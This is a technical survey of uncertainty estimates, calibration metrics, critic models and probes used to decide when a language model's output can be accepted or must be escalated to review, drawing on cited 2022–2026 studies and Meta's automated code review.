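# Uncertainty estimates and outside critique for checking language model outputs: limits and scalability

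## What an uncertainty-and-critique loop is and how it is measured

An uncertainty-and-critique loop is a procedure for checking a language model's output before anyone relies on it. The loop first estimates the probability that the output is wrong. A rule then either accepts the output or passes it to a second model or a person to look for faults. The original model or another one may then revise the output and send it through the loop again. The output can range from a one-word trivia answer to a change in a company's software.

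### One code change from start to finish

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind that Meta runs on its own code. For example, an engineer might want to remove dead code (code that no longer does anything) from a program. The generator, which is the model whose output needs checking, receives the task and prewritten instructions for jobs of that type. It edits the code in a sandbox, runs some checks there, and submits the result as a "diff", Meta's word for a proposed change.

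Fixed rules first exclude diffs that automation may never approve, such as changes to open-source code. The rest go to the Diff Risk Score, a trained model that estimates how likely a change is to cause trouble in production. This is the loop's uncertainty score, although it predicts harm rather than error, since a mistake in a rarely used page may be harmless. The accept-or-escalate rule is a cut-off in the ranking of diffs by risk. The safest 50% may continue without a human for job types with a clean record, but only the safest 20% may do so for most other automated sources.

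The critic, a language model, then reads the diff itself. It sorts every edit into safe types (formatting, added tests, dead code removal) or risk signals (logic errors, security holes) and gives a confidence score out of ten. Automatic approval requires a score of at least eight and no risk signals. All other diffs go to a human reviewer, who can approve, reject or comment on them. If the reviewer comments, the generator acts as reviser and rewrites the diff to address the comments. Diffs that pass every check enter the shared codebase after a delay, during which a person can still stop them.

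The general shape is this:

```
task → generator → uncertainty score → accept or escalate? → accept
                          ↑                     ↓
                       reviser    ←   critic, human reviewer
```

| Part | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | A task | An output |
| Formal checker, such as a test suite | The output and exact rules | Pass or fail, often with an error message |
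| Uncertainty score | The task and the output | A number |
| Accept-or-escalate rule | The number and a threshold | An accepted output, or one that needs more checking |
| Critic | The task and the output | A written list of faults |
| Reviser | The task, the output and the faults | A new output, which goes back for scoring |
| Human reviewer | An escalated output, with any score and criticism | A verdict, or comments for the reviser |

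Builders vary the order of the loop's steps and leave some out. Meta's critic also reads the diffs that pass the risk score, so a diff must pass both to be approved automatically. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) considers a simpler version for coding agents, which would accept finished patches with a high estimate of success and send the others to people.

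### Why anyone builds one

The simple alternative is for a competent person to read everything. This is expensive, so researchers often have to limit human annotation to small samples (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). Reviewers at Meta also have more to read. In one year, lines of code per diff rose by 105.9% and diffs per developer by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, while the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell.

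People can read an output and still miss what is wrong with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, point out that fully checking a piece of code or a factual claim takes a lot of effort and expertise. The problem gets worse when developers train models on human ratings. If raters approve answers that merely look good, training pushes the model towards more such answers.

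Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, but they define it differently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training, where the shortage is of human time. Sam Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, where the shortage is of human skill. Bodkin and colleagues expect time to run out long before skill does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and reviewers can receive more code than they have time to check, even when they could understand it.

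A loop partly addresses the shortages of time and expertise. People can use the score to choose which outputs to read, which saves time. The critic makes up for missing expertise by pointing out a fault that the reader then only has to confirm. This assumes, as Saunders and colleagues state, that confirming a bug is easier than finding one. In debate, another proposed method, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, but the evidence for it is still mainly theoretical, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

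### Calibration and discrimination

An uncertainty score can be good in two separate ways. It has good calibration if its numbers match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are right. It has good discrimination if right outputs tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, even if the numbers don't match those frequencies.

Suppose six of ten code changes work. Score A gives each change a 0.60 chance of being right. Score B gives 0.99 to each of the six good changes and 0.95 to each of the four bad ones. Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes this point with the same constant 0.6. Score B is highly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.97 separates the good changes from the bad ones without error.

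Three measures put figures on this. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* outputs into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of outputs in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

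$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as a bet. If you draw one right and one wrong output at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence, AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

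| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A (always 0.60) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Score B (0.99 or 0.95) | 0.374 | 0.361 | 1.0 |

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and here it ranks the useless score above the useful one. ECE depends on how confidence values are binned. The 0.374 assumes that 0.95 and 0.99 share a bin; narrower bins that separate them give 0.386 for the same score on the same ten changes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins, which makes ECE figures from different papers hard to compare.

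Both mismatches occur in real systems. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex estimate, for 100 programming tasks, the probability that a patch by the same model solved the task. The average estimate was 73%, the true success rate was 35%, and the ECE was 0.42. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from the old scores to new probabilities, reduced the ECE to 0.01. But this rescaling doesn't change how the patches are ranked, and the AUROC was still 0.58, with a confidence interval that includes chance. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) report the reverse case in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained a model on trivia to predict which questions it could answer, then tested it on arithmetic. The AUROC was 0.928, but the Brier score was poor at 0.194 (a constant guess of 0.5 gets 0.25). Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training improved the Brier score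 to 0.042.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it does not show whether confidence matches actual accuracy. They also found no calibration figures in the nine recent model reports they examined. Yona and colleagues recommend prioritizing discrimination, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the confidence that models state is often on the wrong scale. Discrimination seems more important for an accept-or-escalate rule, because an operator with some labelled examples can correct the scale or move the threshold, but neither step helps a score that ranks correct and incorrect outputs poorly. Calibration matters more when someone reads the score as a probability, for instance to weigh the harm from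 an error against the effort of a review.

### Coverage, precision and recall

AUROC describes a score across all thresholds, but a working loop needs a single threshold. Coverage is the share of outputs that the loop accepts without escalation at that threshold. It doesn't show how many of the accepted outputs are wrong, so *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports it together with the accuracy of the accepted outputs, the share of errors that the rule catches and the share that escapes. Letting fewer errors escape can mean rejecting many correct outputs. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 could cut the error rate from 25% to 5% only by discarding 52% of the right answers.

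Recall is the share of real faults that a check reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. In an example Meta gives of what its risk score can do, the score flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose, using an invented rate, that ten diffs in 10,000 cause an incident. The score flags 1,000 diffs, including six of the ten bad ones, so recall is 60% and precision is 0.6%. If everything unflagged goes through, coverage is 90% and four bad diffs escape. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage an incident does and who has to read the 994 harmless diffs that were flagged.

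Outcome figures can also overstate a critic's effect. Diffs that went through Meta's automated review caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other diffs, but the system selects low-risk diffs, so much of that gap would probably appear even if its critic did nothing.

For a critic, low precision wears people out. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave up some recall in OpenAI's code reviewer on purpose, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want comments for which this value is high:

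$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a real bug caught early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20 (again invented numbers). A comment is then worth posting only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. In practice, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate only roughly approximates precision, since people sometimes ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real codebase. OpenAI's test set contains only faults that people had already identified.

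### Where the parts came from

The main parts of the loop appeared separately in 2022. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as a confidence score. Answers that their largest model scored above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers in general. Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries, and human raters who had these critiques found about 50% more faults than raters who didn't. OpenAI later applied the idea to code with CriticGPT.

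*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) followed, and it needed no training. It prompted one model to write an answer, criticise it and revise it, for up to four rounds or until the feedback signalled that nothing was left to fix. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points. On mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points, largely because the critic missed the errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Later coding agents have a stricter source of criticism. In an example from *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a patch, runs the tests, and uses the error messages to criticise and revise its work.

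The way uncertainty scores are used has also changed. Traditionally, they were attached to finished answers for someone to read. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, survey systems that use the scores to decide what to do next. In one, a model writing code measures its uncertainty at the start of a new line and, only if the value exceeds a threshold, reasons step by step before continuing. Other systems use uncertainty to decide when an agent should search the web or ask the user a question. Adams and colleagues describe the same change at Meta, which once used risk scores to alert reviewers to dangerous diffs and now uses them to approve safe ones.

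A bad ranking wastes some of a reviewer's time when it appears on their screen, but it puts the faulty change into production when an automatic rule acts on it. Dataset-wide figures can also hide weaknesses in a score that matter for automatic use. Some systems generate several attempts at one question and use confidence to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues report that scores with strong calibration across a whole dataset are often poor at distinguishing right attempts from wrong ones on a single question.

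## Reading uncertainty from a model's own answers

The simplest uncertainty scores come from the model that produced the answer and need no extra training. An operator can read the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, ask the model to rate its confidence, or run the same task several times and check whether the answers agree.

| Signal | Procedure | Access needed | Extra cost per output | Typical failure |
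|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average the model's uncertainty over the words it wrote | Probabilities for each word | None | A wrong answer gets a probability near 1 |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number from 0 to 100 | Text only | A few words, or one more call | Nearly all the numbers fall between 90 and 100 |
| Disagreement | Sample several answers and group them by meaning | Text only | Usually four to nine more full answers | The model repeats one wrong answer |

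### Token probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then picks one. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads that probability. At position *t* in an answer to question *q*, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{x \in V} p(x \mid x_{<t}, q)\,\log_2 p(x \mid x_{<t}, q)$$

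where *V* is the vocabulary and $x_{<t}$ is the answer so far. A certain token has an entropy of 0 bits, and a toss-up between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. The usual score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens, although Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, also describe a weighted average that gives important tokens more influence. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, use other summaries of the same probabilities, such as the gap between the two likeliest tokens. All of these come from a single answer, so they add nothing to the cost of generating it.

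Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see every token probability, but users of closed models see only those the company returns. When Thoria and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Claude models returned none. According to *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026), these probabilities are increasingly unavailable for recent models.

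Token entropy also mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" has high entropy at the first token, even though both answers name the same city. For a checking loop, low entropy on a wrong answer is worse. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured token entropy in models with 360 million to about one billion parameters on five sets of short questions. The average was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 test combinations, for right and wrong answers alike. The 35 combinations cover only four different small models, so the evidence is thinner than the count suggests. Such models tend to reply with a bare letter or a "yes" and give it a probability above 0.999, so an entropy threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

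The most useful part of a long answer for predicting failure may be near the start. Thoria and colleagues had nine models reason step by step through problems in mathematics, science and coding. They fitted a simple classifier to the token measures and varied how much of the reasoning it received, from the first 128 tokens to the whole text. For some combinations of model and dataset, the classifier predicted failure best from an early stretch and got worse with more text. Thoria and colleagues think the model commits early to a wrong approach in these cases, so later tokens add mostly noise. For other combinations, uncertainty built up throughout and the full text worked best. Their predictions about the two patterns held in 20 of 23 combinations, after they excluded those with very high or very low failure rates. Averaging over the whole text may therefore dilute the signal, and an operator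 would need labelled examples to find out whether it does.

### Confidence in words or numbers

Asking a model for its confidence requires only text output, so it works with any model. The request can go in the same prompt as the task, or in a second call that shows the model its finished answer. The true-or-false question that Kadavath and colleagues used is similar, but it requires access to token probabilities.

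ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used the single-prompt form to compare 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their test, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions in four equal groups. These are physical puzzles, multi-step calculations, recall of particular words from well-known texts, and questions that nobody could answer without direct knowledge, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt asks for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 25 means a random guess among the four options. Each model took the test three times. One human volunteer took it once, with internet access and a minute per question.

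The last column of this table, calculated from the accuracy figures, gives the Brier score a model would get if it stated its average accuracy as its confidence for every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Brier score with one constant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
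| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
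| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a calibrated guesser, who picks at random, always states 25% and gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse. This sounds damning, but the comparison is a little unfair. A constant honest forecast gets a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy, and this is lower for someone who is wrong three times in four than for someone who is right 70% of the time. By the fairer standard in the last column, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than a constant number. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 might as well have repeated one. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Its answers clustered near 25% or between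 80% and 100%, and the high figures were often wrong.

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models didn't always beat older ones. Flash-Lite, for example, came out after the Gemini 2.5 models but has the worst score in the table. Refusals make some of the other results harder to interpret, because the scoring treats each one as a random answer with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions. Across the models, most refusals were on word-recall questions, often on copyright grounds.

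Multiple-choice questions are also very different from the work that a loop usually has to check. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) audited six models on a task closer to an analyst's job. Each model searched a folder of synthetic financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. The folder held only the relevant documents in one condition and also included irrelevant ones in the other. The table covers the answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more, which were the large majority.

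| | Relevant documents only: average stated | Relevant documents only: right | Full folder: average stated | Full folder: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 85.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 97.6% | 85.6% | 97.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

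GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Rescaling could close that gap, but it is harder to fix how little the stated confidence varied. With only the relevant documents in the folder, all 123 of its answers had a stated confidence of 90% or more, so a threshold would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that condition and stated confidence below 90% for 26 of its 123 answers. The 20 answers with stated confidence between 80% and 89% were right 65% of the time. That is still overconfident, but an operator could use the lower confidence to decide which answers to read first.

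Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, acknowledges that the audit has only 41 questions, two of them defective. The automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong because they used an unexpected date format or company name, which exaggerates overconfidence. With the full folder, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80, but a provisional regrading reduced this to about 50%. The exact gaps in the table are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern that many wrong answers come with high confidence.

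Gemini 3.1 Pro's results differed between the two tests. Its preview version tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, but in the audit it stated 99.9% confidence and was right 85% of the time. Good calibration on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a similar limit with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Translating the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, changed calibration little, but calibration was much worse on 201 new questions about local events and public information from Marathi news outlets. On formal proofs, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that many models misjudged how well they had filled gaps in a proof. The errors were mostly overconfidence, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider simple confidence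 thresholds unreliable.

Stated confidence can rank answers poorly too. In Hayes and colleagues' comparison, which pooled answers from several models, its AUROC was only 0.610.

### Disagreement between repeated samples

A model's answers to the same question should vary more from run to run when the model is uncertain, and sampling methods turn this variation into a score. The simplest score is self-consistency, the share of samples that match the most common answer. It works well when the answers are letters or numbers. Free text is harder to score because two differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

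Semantic entropy deals with this by comparing meanings. It has three steps:

1. **Sample.** Put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how the software picks tokens. Five to ten samples are typical.
2. **Group by meaning.** For multiple-choice questions, put identical letters together. For free text, a second model can test whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they belong in one group.
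3. **Compute the entropy over the groups.** If $q_c$ is the share of samples in group *c*, the score is

$$H_{\mathrm{SE}} = -\sum_{c} q_c \log_2 q_c$$

Ma and colleagues describe a version that weights each sample by its probability instead of counting samples equally. Unlike simple counting, which needs only the text, this version requires access to token probabilities.

Mudgal gives an example from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The right answer to the question was B. The model answered D, with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which would normally suggest complete certainty. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. Group D has two of the five samples, and the other three groups have one each:

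$$H_{\mathrm{SE}} = -(0.4\log_2 0.4 + 3 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2) = 0.529 + 1.393 = 1.922 \text{ bits}$$

The value ranges from 0, when all five samples agree, to $\log_2 5$, or 2.32, when all five differ. The threshold in this case was 1.343 bits, so Mudgal's system passed the question to a larger model, which answered B.

The example shows the arithmetic well, but its two entropy figures are hard to reconcile. If the model had given D a probability above 0.999, all five samples would almost certainly have been D. At least one of the figures probably doesn't describe the probabilities that produced the samples, so the contrast between token and semantic entropy may be smaller than Mudgal reports.

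Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Mudgal's system typically used about 640 tokens per question, including calls to the larger model, against 2 to 120 for a single answer. Reasoning models use far more, because each extra sample includes a new, long chain of thought before the answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample and measured how much extra samples improved the uncertainty estimates. It tested three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks and compared stated confidence, agreement between samples, and the plain average of the two. With several samples, stated confidence means the average over the samples that gave the most common answer. The figures are AUROCs.

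| | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics: agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics: both | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences: stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Other sciences: agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Other sciences: both | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
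| Humanities: stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities: agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities: both | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between answers with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight, in all three subject areas. Most of the benefit comes from the second sample, and the next six add 0.02 to 0.04. The combination works well with two samples partly because two answers can only match or differ, and stated confidence can then rank the answers within each of those groups. The two signals' rankings also become more alike as samples are added. Almost any weighting of the signals gave nearly the same result.

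Having the model read and judge its own reasoning in a second pass added little compared with asking it to state its confidence along with the answer. Some subjects stayed hard with every method. On law questions, for example, AUROC rose only from 0.574 with one stated confidence figure to 0.681 with eight samples and both signals.

These results are encouraging when drawing a second sample is practical, but most of the tasks were multiple choice, where grouping answers is trivial. Deciding whether two long reports or code changes mean the same thing is itself a difficult checking problem. The method can also fail on harder questions, where Hayes and colleagues found that several sampling methods performed near chance, even with samples from the model being tested.

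### When the model repeats the same wrong answer

Sampling methods depend on wrong answers varying from sample to sample. If a model has learned something false, or consistently makes the same mistake, it will give the same wrong answer every time. All the samples then fall into one group, its share is 1, and the entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0, the same score a well-known fact would get.

Models commonly repeat the same wrong answer across samples. Ma and colleagues report that, on some datasets, nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. The share depends heavily on the model and the questions. Their precision figures imply that about 44% of unanimous answers were wrong for Qwen3-8B on a Chinese question set, but only about 14% for Baidu's ERNIE-21B on English trivia. Mudgal found the same problem in Gemma3-1B, which was so consistent in its errors that semantic entropy gave the system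 no basis for passing questions to the larger model.

Ma and colleagues argue that the fault comes from using probabilities. A probability only compares an answer with the others the model might have given, and all of them may be wrong. Entropy can therefore show when a model divides its probability among different answers, but not when it never learned the subject.

Ma and colleagues look for the missing information in the logits, the raw scores a model gives every token before it computes probabilities. The model converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, which removes their overall level. For instance, two tokens with logits of 12 and 7 get probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, as do two tokens with logits of 5 and 0. Ma and colleagues think the overall level carries information because earlier work found higher logits on inputs that resemble a model's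 training data. Their score, semantic energy, groups the samples in the same way but averages the negative logits of the tokens in each group, so lower energy means higher confidence.

On questions with unanimous answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.50, as it must when every score is zero, while semantic energy reached between 0.59 and 0.67. Across all questions, semantic energy scored 0.75 to 0.81, against 0.70 to 0.77 for semantic entropy. This is an improvement, but an AUROC of 0.67 still means misranking a right answer and a wrong one about a third of the time. The method also requires logits, which users of closed models generally can't get. The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits. The link between that level and the model's knowledge has been found in some models and may not hold in others.

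Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied how the frequency of repeated errors changes with model size in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They took each model's default answer, drew 15 more samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. So in these model families, sampling misses a growing share of the remaining errors as models get larger. However, Tan and colleagues sampled with fairly low randomness, which makes agreement more likely, so a higher setting might have made some of the self-consistent errors vary.

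They also tested how well different scores separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets.

| | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about the answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy performs so poorly here largely because Tan and colleagues selected errors with total agreement, and no right answer can look more certain than that. The drop in the other two rows is more informative because neither score uses agreement. It suggests that when a model always repeats an answer, it usually also gives that answer a high probability and endorses it when asked. Switching between these signals therefore offers only partial protection. Trained probes of a model's internal states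 also did worse on repeated errors, though a different model often doesn't make the same error.

### Whether reasoning makes confidence more accurate

There is evidence that reasoning at length before answering can help a model detect its own mistakes, but also that it can lead the model to produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence twice, first after seeing only the question and again after writing a step-by-step solution. The second estimate was usually better. For GPT-5.4 on logic puzzles, ECE fell from 0.483 to 0.286. For Claude on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.791. Trivia changed much less, as one would expect if there is little to work out. But Claude's estimates got worse on logic puzzles, where ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Working through a problem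 usually improves the estimate, but a persuasive wrong solution can leave a model more confident than before.

The amount of reasoning has a less clear effect. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, and was 0.121 with high effort. Scores varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs, so the improvement from low to standard is probably real, but the difference between standard and high is probably noise.

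Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that beyond some point more reasoning makes models overconfident. In their account, the first few tokens commit the model to a hypothesis. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the text tends to keep supporting that hypothesis. Confidence rises with the amount of support, but if the hypothesis is wrong, accuracy stays the same.

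The mechanism is plausible and resembles the early commitment that Thoria and colleagues describe, but the experiment is much weaker. It used 47 trick questions, and fewer than half of the 1,368 calls produced a valid response. The experiment varied reasoning length only for the small Llama-3.1-8B, whose ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015 as the limit rose from about 128 to 2,048 tokens. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that this doesn't match the curve they predicted. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. Both results can't be true of the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy.

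*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) gives better evidence that reasoning can inflate confidence. It tests models that answer questions about images, with and without reasoning, on 16 combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in most cases. For example, the ECE of InternVL3-9B on a set of visual mathematics problems rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all 16 cases. Token probability was the best-calibrated measure in 13 cases without reasoning, while agreement was the best in 13 with it. Reasoning probably worsens the calibration of token probabilities because a long argument already implies an answer by the time the model states it, so the final token gets a high probability even if the argument is wrong. Each new sample contains a new argument, which can lead to a different answer.

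*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, however, compared long and short reasoning in one model, gpt-oss-20b, with the same total number of tokens, and found that agreement between samples ranked answers much less well under long reasoning. The model's stated confidence still ranked them well. Neither result establishes how reasoning affects ranking in general. But a score and threshold chosen for a model's short answers may fail once the same model reasons at length, so an operator who changes the reasoning length needs to test them again.

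## Training a predictor of errors

The scores described so far come from the generator without further training, and they tend to fail when it repeats an error with full confidence. A developer who has a collection of answers marked right or wrong can instead train a predictor of errors, which learns features that separate the two groups. The predictor can be a small classifier that takes the generator's internal activity as input, a separate model that takes the text as input, or the generator itself.

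| Method | What it reads | What the developer needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Numbers inside the generator | Graded answers and the generator's weights | Almost none |
| Separate model | The question and the answer | Graded answers | One short call to a small model |
| Trained generator | Its own reasoning and answer | Gradable questions and the ability to train the generator | A few to a few hundred tokens |

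### Probes on internal activations

For every token it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, usually the one at the last token of an answer, and predicts whether the answer is right. Most probes use logistic regression:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers fitted to the graded answers, and σ turns any number into a probability. The generator computes *h* anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. But reading *h* requires access to the model's weights, so customers of closed models can't use probes.

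In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 open-weight models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions. They ran right and wrong answers through each model and used AUROC to measure how well the probe could tell them apart on questions it hadn't seen in training.

| | Probability of "true" when asked | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
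|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Cho and colleagues attribute the probes' advantage to the type of question, since a model's confidence is as high for a misconception as for a fact. The activations still contain information that distinguishes the misconception from the truth. When they shifted Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction *w* as it generated answers, its error rate ranged from 52% to 61%, depending on the sign and size of the shift. Shifts along random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

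The classifier can be even simpler than logistic regression. Cho and colleagues reduced the activations to a few dimensions, averaged them separately for right and wrong answers, and scored each new answer by which average it was closer to. This worked about as well as the trained probe. With 25 labelled examples, the method reached an AUROC of 0.69 on GPT-2, about 90% of its AUROC with the full set.

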